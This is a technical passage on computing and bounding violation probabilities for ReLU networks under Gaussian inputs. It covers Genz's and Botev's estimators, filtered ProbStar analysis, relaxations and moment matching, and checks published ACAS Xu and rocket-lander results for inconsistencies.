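The violation probability p is the sum of the Gaussian masses of these polytopes. For rule P2 on ACAS Xu network 1-6, the sum has 80,621 terms, one for each branch that reaches the unsafe region. Tran and colleagues call the result "the precise probability of safety violation". The list of polytopes is precise, apart from rounding and solver tolerances, but every term in the sum is a numerical estimate.

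### Why the mass has no formula

The product formula for boxes fails for a polytope with slanted faces, because the limits on one variable then depend on another.

The two-input example shows what goes wrong. In terms of the rescaled inputs s and t, its branch with both neurons active is the part of the box where s ≥ |t|/2. Integrating over s is easy and leaves

∫₋₃³ φ(t) [Φ(3) − Φ(|t|/2)] dt = 0.3509,

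where φ is the standard normal density. The product φ(t)Φ(|t|/2) has no elementary antiderivative, so a computer has to do this last integral numerically. With five inputs, four nested integrals remain, and the limits of the inner ones depend on the outer variables.

Symmetry helps compute the probability in a few cases. It gave the masses of the untruncated wedges in the example, and a three-sided cone with its tip at the mean has a formula that uses arcsines. In four or more dimensions, even cones with their tip at the mean have no general elementary formula.

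Numerical integration can compute a single five-dimensional integral to any reasonable precision, given enough time. Computing the violation probability is hard because it requires tens of thousands of these integrals, over polytopes that are often thin, tiny and far from the mean.

### Genz's estimator

The standard method dates from 1992 and is the work of the statistician Alan Genz. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, calls it the default choice in Fortran, Matlab and R. It estimates

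ℓ = P( l ≤ AZ ≤ u ),

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables and the rows of A are the constraints. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change a standard Gaussian, so one can choose a rotation that makes the matrix lower triangular. The first constraint then involves only x₁, the second only x₁ and x₂, and so on. One run of the estimator goes as follows:

1. Find the interval that the first constraint allows for x₁, and record its probability.
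2. Draw x₁ at random from the normal distribution restricted to that interval.
3. Insert this value into the second constraint, which leaves an interval for x₂. Record its probability, draw x₂, and continue in the same way to the last constraint.
4. Multiply the recorded probabilities.

The average of these products over many runs is an unbiased estimate of ℓ.

Without the box limits, the rotated constraints for the wedge a ≥ |b| are x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ −0.75x₁, so a run returns 0.5 × Φ(0.75x₁). Setting x₁ to its three quartiles (0.32, 0.67 and 1.15) gives 0.297, 0.347 and 0.403. Their average is 0.349, and the true mass is 0.352. Three runs come this close because each returns a number between 0.25 and 0.5, whereas a plain random sample only counts as a hit or a miss.

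The error shrinks faster with evenly spread "quasi-random" points than with random ones. With n points in d dimensions, it shrinks like (ln n)^d / n instead of 1/√n. A single set of evenly spread points gives no statistical estimate of the error, so Botev follows Genz and Bretz and repeats the calculation with twelve random shifts of the points. He calculates the reported error from the spread of the twelve averages.

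That error is estimated from the same draws, and Botev warns that it can be "notoriously unreliable". For example, the region x₁ ≥ 0, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6 has mass 0.0036. The method draws x₁ from the positive half of the bell curve and averages the values of 0.5 × Φ(2x₁ − 6). About 90% of the region's mass lies beyond x₁ = 2, but only one draw in 22 lands there. A typical draw, x₁ = 0.67, gives a value below one millionth. In about 39% of runs of twenty random draws, none lands beyond x₁ = 2. The average is then about a tenth of the true mass, and the spread is usually small, which makes the estimate look accurate.

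Genz and Bretz reduce the problem by reordering the constraints. This would fix the small example here, because the other constraint hardly matters once 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6 comes first. Reordering can't help when all the constraints are equally restrictive. In one such test by Botev, the reported relative error of Genz's estimator is 0.08% in five dimensions, 0.8% in ten and 37% in twenty.

### Minimax tilting

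Botev keeps the sequential scheme but draws each variable from a normal distribution with a shifted mean μₖ, restricted to the same interval as before. A weight corrects for the shift. If l̃ₖ and ũₖ are the ends of the k-th interval, a run returns

exp( −μᵀx + ½‖μ‖² ) × ∏ₖ [ Φ(ũₖ − μₖ) − Φ(l̃ₖ − μₖ) ].

The average is correct for any μ. Botev chooses the μ that minimizes the largest value any run could return, hence "minimax". This problem has a unique solution, which a convex solver can find.

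For the region x₁ ≥ 0, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, the solution is μ₁ ≈ 2.62 and μ₂ = 0. Nearly three quarters of the draws now land beyond x₁ = 2, and no run can return an estimate above 0.0072. The mass is the expected value of these estimates, so 0.0072 is also a guaranteed upper bound on it, about twice the true value.

The cap makes a proper confidence interval possible. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded random quantities, gives an accuracy of ±0.0001 with 95% confidence after about 9,600 independent runs. Counting hits and misses would need 184 million samples for the same guarantee, because those samples range from 0 to 1. Botev also derives a guaranteed lower bound on the mass. In the five-dimensional test above, the two bounds are 2.4505 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.48 × 10⁻⁶, about 1% apart, and the estimated relative error falls from 0.08% to 0.002%. In twenty dimensions, the error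 falls from 37% to 0.03%.

Genz's method gives an error estimate, and Botev's can give an error guarantee, but StarV's published results include neither. For the exact runs, Tran and colleagues list lower and upper bounds that agree in all six digits, so the bounds must leave out the integration error.

### More constraints than variables

Botev's results assume that A has no more rows than there are variables, but the branches of a ReLU network produce far more. On network 1-6, the 376,352 branches went through an average of at least 18 splits each. With the five pairs of input limits and the four inequalities of the unsafe region, the average is at least 27 rows in only five variables. Many of these rows may be redundant, but a bounded polytope with slanted faces generally needs more than five. Tran writes the ProbStar integral in Botev's form without restricting the number of rows.

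One workaround is to draw the first four variables as before and use all the remaining constraints together to determine the interval for the fifth. The estimate stays unbiased, but for some draws the interval is empty and the run returns zero. For a thin polytope, nearly all runs might return zero, making the method little better than hit-or-miss sampling.

Another way to compute the probability is to treat the 27 constraint values as a 27-dimensional Gaussian. Its covariance matrix has rank five and therefore no inverse, so software may add a small number to the diagonal to make it invertible. This is equivalent to adding noise to each constraint, which blurs the polytope's faces. The computed probability hardly changes for a large polytope, but it can be wrong by a large factor for one thinner than the blur.

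Dropping constraints until Botev's condition holds only enlarges the polytope, so the resulting upper bound is still valid for the original polytope. That bound may be far too high, though, and the lower bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### Inputs outside the box

The sum p covers only inputs inside the box, which will be called B here. For five inputs under the usual convention, the input probability P(B) is 0.98657, which leaves 1.34% of the Gaussian outside. There are three reasonable ways to state a violation probability, and they treat this remainder differently. In the two-input example, where P(B) is 0.99461, they give these values:

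| Reading | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | The input is in the box and violates the rule: p | 0.0653 |
| Conditional | The input violates the rule, given that it is in the box: p / P(B) | 0.0656 |
| Unbounded | An input from the full Gaussian violates the rule | 0.0669 |

The unbounded figure is the probability that a ≥ 1, which is 0.0668, plus a small amount from inputs such as (0.9, −1.2), which also give an output above 2 but lie outside the box.

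ProbStars give the joint probability p that an input lies in the box B and violates the property. The analysis doesn't cover inputs outside the box, so the violation probability over all inputs could be anything from p, if all of those outside are safe, to p + 1 − P(B), if all of them are unsafe. Tran and colleagues report these as the minimum and maximum violation probability, which are 0.0653 and 0.0707 in the example. When the analysis has also discarded branches, the minimum uses the lower bound on p and the maximum uses the upper bound.

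The probability mass outside the box matters little when violations are common, but it accounts for most of the maximum violation probability when they are rare. On network 1-6, the exact run gives a minimum of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and a maximum of 0.0134, about 1,500 times the minimum. Nearly all of that maximum is mass outside the box.

A wider box would narrow the gap but create more branches. For the five inputs together, the probability outside the box is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at five standard deviations and about 10⁻⁸ at six. Widening the box makes little sense for rule P2, however, because the bearing already covers the full circle and a wider box would only repeat directions. The conditional reading seems better there, since the tails of the Gaussian don't correspond to any new encounters.

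### Checking the published values

Three ACAS Xu queries appear in both the original 2023 ProbStar results, which Goubault and Putot reproduce, and the 2025 *StarV* paper. The filtered analysis discards branches with a probability below 10⁻⁵. Its lower bound is the violating probability mass in the branches it keeps, and its upper bound is that mass plus the discarded mass.

| Query | Results | Exact analysis | Filtered bounds |
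| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P2, network 1-6 | 2023 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0528 |
| P2, network 1-6 | 2025 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 |
| P3, network 1-7 | 2023 | 0.976871 | 0.9801 to 0.9804 |
| P3, network 1-7 | 2025 | 0.986574 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 |
| P4, network 1-9 | 2023 | 0.989244 | 0.9796 to 0.98 |
| P4, network 1-9 | 2025 | 0.989244 | 0.989244 to 0.989244 |

The P3 and P4 rows are the easiest to check because every input in the box violates the rule. Goubault and Putot's guaranteed value of 1 for both queries is the conditional probability. The joint probability must equal the input probability, which is 0.986574 for P3 and 0.989244 for P4. Of the four exact values, only the 2023 value for P3 is wrong.

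Three of the four filtered intervals lie entirely below the correct value. Since every input violates the rule, the kept and discarded masses should add up to the input probability, and the upper bound should be exactly right. In the 2025 results for P3, the kept mass is 0.984972 and the discarded mass is 0.000335, which leaves 0.00127 unaccounted for, almost four times the width of the interval. The two intervals from 2023 miss by 0.0062 and 0.0092, about twenty times their widths. In the 2023 results for P3, the reported exact value lies below the interval's lower bound, while the true value lies above its upper bound.

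The reasoning behind the upper bound is sound, but it requires correct probability masses. If a tool only estimates them, the computed bound can fall below the true violation probability, so the tool would have to widen the interval by the estimation error.

Nobody has established the correct violation probability for P2 on network 1-6. The 2023 exact value is 2.06 times the 2025 one, although the branches depend only on the network and the box. Tran and colleagues also used Monte Carlo sampling, running the network on ten million random inputs and counting violations. This gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or four violations. The expected count is about 91 under the 2025 exact value and about 187 under the 2023 value.

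Chance can't explain this, because if 91 hits were expected, the probability of seeing four or fewer would be around 10⁻³³. The sample alone, with four hits in ten million, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the true probability, and the 2025 exact value is about nine times the upper limit. Goubault and Putot's guaranteed bounds for this query, 0 and 0.02, are too wide to distinguish between the three figures.

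Tran and colleagues call their results consistent with those of three other verification tools, but those tools only determine whether a violation exists, not how probable it is.

### Possible causes

One possible explanation is estimation error that accumulates over many small polytopes. The 80,621 terms have an average mass of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Random errors would largely cancel. If every term were off by 10% in a random direction and the terms were of similar size, the sum would be off by less than 0.1%. But consistently overestimating each polytope by just 10⁻¹⁰ would account for nearly the whole published value, and an integration routine could easily treat an error that small as zero. Botev quotes users of Genz's estimator who had numerical problems with very small probabilities and left out all those at or below 10⁻⁶.

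The same small overestimate on every polytope doesn't fit both runs. The filtered run kept only 2,662 unsafe branches, yet its lower bound of 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ is still almost ten times the sampled value. If the true probability equaled that bound, one would expect 39 violations in the sample rather than four. To produce that gap, the overestimate would have to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per polytope, twelve times what the exact run needs. A bias that grows with the size of the branch, or one that comes mainly from badly shaped polytopes, could still explain both runs.

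The samples may also have come from a different distribution, since Tran and colleagues don't state which one they used. The samples can't follow the joint reading, because sampling gives 1 for P3 and P4 rather than 0.987 and 0.989. A Gaussian cut off at the box would fit those two results, but for network 1-6 it would raise the expected number of violations only from 91 to 92.

A uniform distribution over the box would fit them as well, and it could explain the gap for network 1-6. In five dimensions, the Gaussian density at the centre of the box is about 79 times the uniform density. The exact value is 23 times the sampled one, so the violating inputs would need to lie roughly 1.6 standard deviations from the centre. A typical draw from the Gaussian lies about 2.2 standard deviations away, but 1.6 is not implausible. A uniform distribution would not explain why the two exact results differ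 by a factor of two.

The 2023 value for P3 is wrong as a joint probability under the stated input distribution, and so are three of the filtered intervals. Integration error is the most likely reason, but the reported values can't rule out a programming error that lost some branches. For network 1-6, at least one of the two exact values is wrong if both runs used the same Gaussian. Whether the 2025 value is also wrong depends on where the samples came from.

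A billion samples from the stated Gaussian would settle which value is right, and would take about six hours at the speed Tran and colleagues report. The samples should contain about 9,000 violations if the 2025 value is right and about 400 if the sampled one is. Adding up the probabilities of all 376,352 branches would be another check, because the total has to be 0.986574. But a correct total would not prove the small terms right, since errors of 10⁻¹⁰ are too small to notice in a sum close to 1.

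ProbStars combine reliable sets with estimated probability masses, so papers have disagreed about whether to call the method guaranteed. In 2024, Goubault and Putot presented fully guaranteed probability bounds as an advantage of their own method over ProbStars. In 2026, they and Pifarre-Esquerda listed ProbStars among the "guaranteed methods", which they contrasted with sampling. The published numbers support the 2024 view that ProbStars' probability bounds are not fully guaranteed.

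### An error in a later comparison

The figures for network 1-6 contain another error. Li and colleagues compare their own method with filtered ProbStars on nine P2 queries and report bounds on the probability that the output is safe. For network 1-6, they give a ProbStar upper bound of 0.997192, which would mean a violation probability of at least 0.0028, 150 times the exact value from 2023.

In the other eight rows, one minus the upper safe probability matches the lower violation bound from 2023, up to rounding. For network 3-7, for example, 1 − 0.997681 = 0.002319, which is exactly the 2023 bound. For network 1-6, the 2023 bound is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, but Li and colleagues' figure corresponds to 2.8 × 10⁻³. Only the exponent differs, so this is almost certainly a conversion error, and the correct upper bound is 0.999997.

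The lower safe bounds are correct in all nine rows. Each equals one minus the upper violation bound minus the 1.34% outside the box, in line with StarV's maximum. Correcting the slip widens the ProbStar interval for network 1-6 from 0.0635 to 0.0663. Li and colleagues' own interval is still narrower, at 0.0153, so the correction shifts the comparison slightly in their favour. The slip matters mainly to someone who takes 0.0028 as a proven minimum rate of violations.

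### Rare violations

The best argument for computing probabilities from sets concerns very small ones. With n samples and violation probability p, the relative standard error of plain sampling is about 1/√(np). An accuracy of 10% therefore takes about 100/p samples:

| Query | Exact value | Samples for 10% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P2, network 1-6 (2025) | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 million |
| First tilting rule, rocket lander network 0 (2023) | 7.98 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 billion |
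| P2, network 5-3 (2023) | 1.82 × 10⁻⁹ | 55 billion |

The set-based method is no faster than sampling for network 1-6. Ten million samples took Tran and colleagues 223 seconds, while their exact run took 1,287 seconds and their filtered run took 228. For network 5-3, however, 55 billion samples would take two weeks at the same sampling speed, while the exact run of 2023 took seven minutes on different hardware.

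But that sampling speed is very low. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so one evaluation takes around 26,000 arithmetic operations, and 55 billion evaluations take 1.4 × 10¹⁵. A graphics card that sustains ten trillion operations per second would finish in under three minutes. Tran and colleagues also mention memory problems when the violation probability is low, but a program can avoid these by processing the samples in batches and keeping only a running count. For networks this small, brute-force sampling is practical for violation probabilities down to perhaps 10⁻¹¹. Larger networks require more computation per sample, but they usually increase the computation for exact analysis even more.

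Below that level, the set-based approach has an advantage in principle because it has already located the violating polytopes and wastes no samples on the safe part of the box. Botev proves that, under mild conditions, the relative error of the tilted estimator tends to zero as the region moves further into the tail. In a 50-dimensional test, he estimates a mass of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵³ with a relative error of 0.06%, which plain sampling could not feasibly do. It is unknown whether StarV's integrals come close to this accuracy on polytopes with dozens of constraints, and network 1-6 gives reason for doubt.

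A probability of zero is easier to trust than a tiny positive one because it doesn't require computing an integral. If no branch reaches the unsafe region, the linear programs alone show that no input in the box violates the rule. The 2023 exact results give zero for the second tilting rule on both rocket lander networks. By comparison, ten million samples without a violation would show only that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷, with 95% confidence.

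## Discarding unlikely branches and what is lost layer by layer

For rule P2 on ACAS Xu network 1-6, the exact analysis produces 376,352 branches with an average probability mass of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, so much of the computation goes into regions that a random input almost never reaches. The filtered analysis discards every branch whose mass is below a user-set threshold, the filtering probability p_f. It needs less time and memory, but it returns an interval for the violation probability instead of a single value.

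### The algorithm and its bounds

The discarded mass D starts at zero. For each layer, the algorithm performs three steps:

1. It applies the affine map and the ReLU splits to every surviving branch, as in the exact analysis.
2. It estimates the Gaussian mass of each resulting branch.
3. It removes every branch whose mass is below p_f and adds that mass to D.

After the last layer, the algorithm intersects the surviving branches with the unsafe region and sums the masses of the intersections. If K is this sum, the violation probability p satisfies

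K ≤ p ≤ K + D.

Because branch probabilities add up, the violation probability p equals K, the probability of the violating inputs in the kept branches, plus the probability of those in the discarded branches. The second term is unknown, but it lies between 0 and D, the total probability of the discarded branches.

This assumes accurate integrals, and the published intervals for P3 and P4 show that integration errors can push the upper bound below the true value. Computing D as the input probability minus the mass of the surviving branches is more robust, because the upper bound then no longer depends on thousands of tiny integrals, although the filter still drops branches based on them. For P3 on network 1-7, this subtraction would have given the correct upper bound.

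The threshold also limits the number of branches. The remaining branches are disjoint and each has a probability mass of at least p_f, so there can be at most 1/p_f of them after any layer. For p_f = 10⁻⁵ the limit is 100,000, compared with a worst case of about 2 × 10³⁸ for the exact analysis of a network of this size. The count can be higher within a layer, because the filter runs only after all 50 neurons have split their sets. Filtering after every neuron would limit the count to 2/p_f, but would require many more integrals.

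### Each layer can only add to the gap

The interval has width D, which is the sum of the losses in the m hidden layers:

D = D₁ + D₂ + ⋯ + D_m.

No term is negative, so an extra layer can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. A branch that the algorithm discards in layer 2 might have led only to safe outputs, but the algorithm still counts its whole probability mass in the upper bound, as if every input in it violated the rule.

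Filtering early loses no more probability mass than filtering once at the end, and it saves the work of splitting the discarded branches further. When a branch splits, neither piece can have more mass than the branch itself. If a branch falls below p_f in layer 2, all its descendants in the last layer would also be below p_f, so a single filter there would discard the same inputs. The total mass discarded after any layer is therefore the combined mass of all the exact branches at that point that are individually below p_f.

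The gap therefore depends on how finely the network divides the input box. In the 2025 run on network 1-6 with p_f = 10⁻⁵, 4,874 branches are kept and D is 0.0538. If the integrals are accurate, the other 371,478 branches of the exact analysis have a total probability of 0.0538, an average of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ each. The kept branches make up 1.3% of all branches and contain 94.5% of the input probability.

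One exact run would therefore also be enough to study every threshold. Someone who recorded the mass of each branch after each layer could calculate the mass discarded at each layer for any p_f.

### The two-input example with a filter

In the worked example, the two branches with a single active neuron each have probability mass 0.1464, and the other two each have 0.3509. All the violating mass, 0.0653, lies in the branch with both neurons active.

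With p_f = 0.15, the filter discards the two smaller branches. The lower bound is still 0.0653 because the remaining branches contain all the violating mass. The upper bound rises to 0.0653 + 0.2928 = 0.358 because it counts the discarded mass as if it were violating.

The interval changes in jumps as the threshold p_f varies. A threshold below 0.146 discards no branches and gives the exact value. One between 0.147 and 0.350 gives the interval above. One above 0.351 discards every branch, and the bounds become 0 and 0.995, which hold for any network on this box.

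Adding a second hidden layer shows the effect of depth. Its only neuron computes r = max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the outputs of the first hidden layer, and r is the network's output. Since r ≥ 1 exactly when p + q ≥ 2, the violation probability hasn't changed. But the new neuron adds a split at a = 0.5 to the branch where both first-layer neurons are active. The filter keeps the part with a ≥ 0.5, which has mass 0.218, and discards the rest, which has mass 0.133, even though r = 0 everywhere in the discarded part. The interval is now 0.0653 to 0.491. The first layer contributes 0.293 to the gap and the second 0.133.

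### Measured gaps and times

For P2 on network 1-6, Tran and colleagues report that filtering at p_f = 10⁻⁵ cuts the time from 1,287 to 228 seconds. The lower bound, 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, is within a factor of 2.4 of the exact value, but the upper bound, 0.0538, is about 5,900 times too high. If the exact value is right, only about 0.01% of the discarded mass violates P2.

Filtering reduces the number of final branches by a factor of 77 but the running time by a factor of only 5.6. The exact run takes 3.4 milliseconds per final branch and the filtered run takes 47. Part of the difference comes from processing branches that the filter later discards. The rest comes from integration, since the filter needs the probability mass of every branch in every layer. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this step may be computationally demanding. On small problems, it can take more time than filtering saves.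 In the 2023 measurements for P3 on network 1-7, the filtered run took 4.7 seconds and the exact run took 3.6.

Goubault and Putot reproduce the 2023 measurements for nine networks under P2 and for the rocket lander:

| Query | Filtered bounds at p_f = 10⁻⁵ | Exact value | Filtered time (s) | Exact time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P2, network 1-6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0528 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 207 | 1,424 |
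| P2, network 2-2 | 0.0195 to 0.094 | 0.0354 | 299 | 2,103 |
| P2, network 2-9 | 0.000255 to 0.107 | 0.000998 | 505 | 4,561 |
| P2, network 3-1 | 0.0305 to 0.0726 | 0.0445 | 203 | 1,086 |
| P2, network 3-6 | 0.0208 to 0.107 | 0.0336 | 452 | 5,224 |
| P2, network 3-7 | 0.00232 to 0.075 | 0.00405 | 331 | 2,598 |
| P2, network 4-1 | 0.00104 to 0.0716 | 0.00231 | 305 | 1,871 |
| P2, network 4-7 | 0.0208 to 0.108 | 0.0410 | 419 | 3,408 |
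| P2, network 5-3 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0326 | 1.82 × 10⁻⁹ | 140 | 419 |
| Lander network 0, first tilting rule | 4.15 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0675 | 7.98 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,159 | 5,904 |
| Lander network 0, second tilting rule | 0 to 0.105 | 0 | 2,216 | 13,133 |
| Lander network 1, first tilting rule | 0 to 0.0536 | 8.68 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,230 | 5,164 |
| Lander network 1, second tilting rule | 0 to 0.0162 | 0 | 449 | 1,496 |

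Filtering makes these runs 3 to 12 times faster, but the P2 intervals are too wide to show that any network is worse than another, even though the exact values differ by a factor of more than 20 million. The highest lower bound is 0.0305, for network 3-1, and the lowest upper bound is 0.0326, for network 5-3, so all nine intervals contain every value between 0.0305 and 0.0326.

The networks with the longest exact runs also tend to have the widest intervals. Network 5-3 has the shortest run and the narrowest interval, while 2-9, 3-6 and 4-7 have the three longest runs and the three widest intervals. This fits the argument that when a network divides the box more finely, there are more branches to process and more of the probability lies in pieces below the threshold.

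The lower bound is more useful for P2, where it is between 15% and 87% of the exact value. It is zero for the first tilting rule on lander network 1, because the filter discards every branch with a violation. It is also zero for the second rule on lander network 0, which never violates that rule. A lower bound of zero from the filtered analysis is therefore no evidence of safety. The filtered analysis also cannot prove safety once it has discarded anything, because the upper bound is then positive.

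Li and colleagues reran the lander queries in 2026 with a much higher threshold, p_f = 10⁻³, which they also applied to their own method. The gaps were between 0.36 and 0.83, compared with 0.016 to 0.105 at 10⁻⁵. The new gaps also include the mass outside the box, which is counted as unknown and probably accounts for about 0.024 of each. Without it, raising the threshold a hundredfold multiplies the gaps by about 8 to 21. For the second rule on network 0, the surviving branches have a combined mass of only 0.168, so there are at most 168 of them. The runs took two to four minutes in parallel, but an upper bound of around 0.8 is almost uninformative when the violation probability is zero according to the exact analysis.

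Neither Tran and colleagues nor Li and colleagues break the discarded mass down by layer, so it isn't clear where in the network most of the loss occurs. The later layers seem more likely, because branches get smaller with every split. The 2025 run on network 1-6 must have discarded at least 5,383 branches, since each one adds less than 10⁻⁵ to the total of 0.0538.

A threshold of 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ would certainly keep the gap below the exact value of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, because the exact analysis has 376,352 branches and D is therefore less than 376,352 × p_f. A higher threshold might also work, but nobody has published the distribution of branch masses needed to check.

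### Why the triangle relaxation gives only lower and upper probabilities

Yes-or-no verifiers can use the triangle relaxation to avoid the growing number of branches. But each predicate variable β that the relaxation adds has bounds and no probability distribution.

A fixed α therefore leaves a range of possible outputs, Y(α). If every output in the range is unsafe, α certainly violates the rule. If none is, α is certainly safe. Otherwise the relaxation leaves α undecided. With U as the unsafe region, this gives

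P( Y(α) ⊆ U ) ≤ p ≤ P( Y(α) ∩ U ≠ ∅ ).

The left side is called a lower probability and the right side an upper probability. Goubault and Putot use the same rule for their sets. They divide the probability among pieces, and count a piece towards the lower bound if it lies entirely inside the region of interest and towards the upper bound if it touches the region.

The two-input example shows how much the relaxation loses. The inputs to both neurons, a − b and a + b, range from −3 to 3. The triangle for neuron p allows any value between max(0, a − b) and (a − b + 3)/2, and the one for q is the same with a + b. Adding the two gives

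max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b) ≤ y ≤ a + 3.

A violation, y ≥ 2, is certain when a ≥ 1 and possible when a ≥ −1. The lower probability is therefore 0.0653 and the upper probability is 0.929. This interval is much wider than the 0.065 to 0.358 from the filter with p_f = 0.15. The lower probability is exact only because y increases with both neurons' outputs and the lower edges of each triangle coincide with the ReLU.

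Giving β a distribution would produce a single number, but that number would not be meaningful. Suppose the two βs were independent and each uniform over its range. At the input (0, 0), the true output is 0, which satisfies the rule. But each β would range from 0 to 1.5, so the calculation would assign a 22% chance that their sum reaches 2 and violates the rule.

Goubault and Putot measured this loss on the same example. One of their methods, probabilistic zonotopes, passes a single relaxed set through the network and bounds the probability of y ≥ 2 between 0 and 0.934 under the Gaussian. The upper bound is close to the value from the triangles. The lower bound is worse because a zonotope has to enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram rather than a triangle, and the lower edge of the parallelogram runs below the ReLU. That edge gives only the bound y ≥ a, so a violation is certain only at a ≥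 2, the edge of the box.

The problem gets worse in deeper networks, because each new triangle is built on ranges that earlier triangles have already widened, and the number of variables grows. In yes-or-no queries on the image network VGG16, Tran and colleagues end up with 358 predicate variables when 200 pixels can change and 4,871 when 3,000 can. The extra variables come from the relaxation, and computing an upper probability would require eliminating all of them.

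The relaxation could still help with the branches that the filter discards, because there we only need to know whether a branch can reach the unsafe region. If a relaxed set that starts from a discarded branch never reaches that region, neither does the branch, and its probability mass can be subtracted from the upper bound. In the lander queries with an exact value of zero, no discarded branch reaches the unsafe region, so a sufficiently tight check would bring the upper bound down to zero. This takes one extra pass, without splits, for each discarded branch.

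*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), another version of the paper by Boetius and colleagues, applies this kind of check to parts of the input space. It uses a linear relaxation to bound the network's output on each part. If these output bounds show that the whole part satisfies or violates the property, the method adds the part's probability mass to the corresponding probability bound. Only undecided parts need further splitting.

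### Fitting a Gaussian to each layer

Moment matching also avoids branches, by ignoring the polytopes and describing each layer's output with its mean and covariance. It treats the output as Gaussian, computes the mean and covariance after the next layer, fits a new Gaussian to them and repeats. It takes a fixed number of matrix operations per layer, however many linear pieces the network has. It also needs no bounded box, and it works for some curved activation functions.

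Until recently, even the moments were approximate. Many methods ignored the correlation between neurons or replaced the network with a linear function. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives exact formulas for the mean and full covariance after one layer, for ReLU and several other activation functions. On random networks with a large input variance, three older methods had median errors 33, 340 and 2,000 times as large as this method's. These errors are distances from the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, so they measure the accuracy of the moments but not whether the output is Gaussian.

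In the two-input example the output clearly isn't Gaussian. With the full Gaussian input, y has mean 0.595 and standard deviation 0.760, and the formulas give both exactly because there is only one hidden layer. The tails are still wrong:

| Event | True probability | Fitted Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y < 0 | 0 | 0.217 |
| y ≥ 2 | 0.0669 | 0.032 |
| y ≥ 4 | 0.00135 | 0.0000038 |

The fitted Gaussian underestimates the violation probability by half, and its estimate for the rarer event y ≥ 4 is about 360 times too low. These errors matter more in verification than in applications that use only the mean and variance, because violations are usually in the tails.

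A fitted Gaussian can also overestimate the probability of a violation. In one of Kuang and Lin's counterexamples, a hidden neuron returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its fitted Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The next neuron switches on only if this value reaches 3, which never happens, but the fitted Gaussian gives it a probability of 0.023. If switching on were the violation, the method would report this probability instead of zero.

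### Error bounds for fitted distributions

Kuang and Lin bound the error in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Let eₖ be the error after layer k, λₖ the layer's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance) and ηₖ the new error from replacing its output with a Gaussian. Then

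eₖ ≤ λₖ eₖ₋₁ + ηₖ.

The input is exactly Gaussian, so e₀ = 0. After three layers the bound is

e₃ ≤ η₃ + λ₃η₂ + λ₃λ₂η₁.

Errors add up layer by layer here too, but the bound multiplies each one by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers. Discarding a probability mass of 0.01 in the first layer widens the final interval by exactly 0.01, whereas the bound on an error of 0.01 in the first fitted Gaussian grows by a factor of 243 over five layers if the constants are all 3, and shrinks if they are below 1. Kuang and Lin call the bound loose.

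It also takes another step to get from this distance to a violation probability. Moving probability a tiny distance across the edge of the unsafe region barely changes the Wasserstein distance, but it can change the violation probability a lot. For an error e and any margin δ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

p ≤ P( the fitted output lies within δ of U ) + e/δ.

A small δ makes the second term large, and a large δ enlarges the region in the first. One of Kuang and Lin's trained test networks has an error of 0.111, so keeping e/δ at 0.01 would require a margin δ of about 11 output units. A violation probability of 10⁻⁵ would require a far smaller error. On the same network, a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance still has an error of 0.095, so more accurate moments could reduce the error by only about a seventh.

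More flexible distributions can reduce that remaining error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses a mixture of Gaussians for networks with random weights. Its Wasserstein bound also accumulates over the hidden layers, but a mixture can represent several peaks in the output distribution, which a single Gaussian can't.

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) replaces the input distribution with finitely many points. The method divides the input space into regions and moves the probability of each region to one point. The average distance moved is an upper bound on the error at the input. The method then evaluates the function exactly at each point and bounds the error at the output. It can make its own contribution to the error as small as the user likes, but this may take a very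 large number of points. In d dimensions, the error of the best choice of n points shrinks like n^(−1/d), so with five inputs, halving it takes about 32 times as many points. The largest examples tested in the paper have ten dimensions.

A third option is to add corrections to the Gaussian. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track cumulants, a series of quantities that begins with the mean and covariance. The higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they describe how far a layer's output is from Gaussian. For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method estimated the mean output more accurately than sampling with the same computation, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage over sampling in estimating tail probabilities grew as the events became rarer.

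Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error averaged over randomly drawn weights, for wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. For L hidden layers of width n and cumulants up to order K, they conjecture that the relative mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, which would mean the error grows with depth and shrinks with width. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture bounds the error for a particular trained network. For an ACAS Xu controller, the filtered analysis gives a wide interval that is valid if its integrals are accurate, while the cumulant method gives only an estimate.

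## Other ways to bound the same probability

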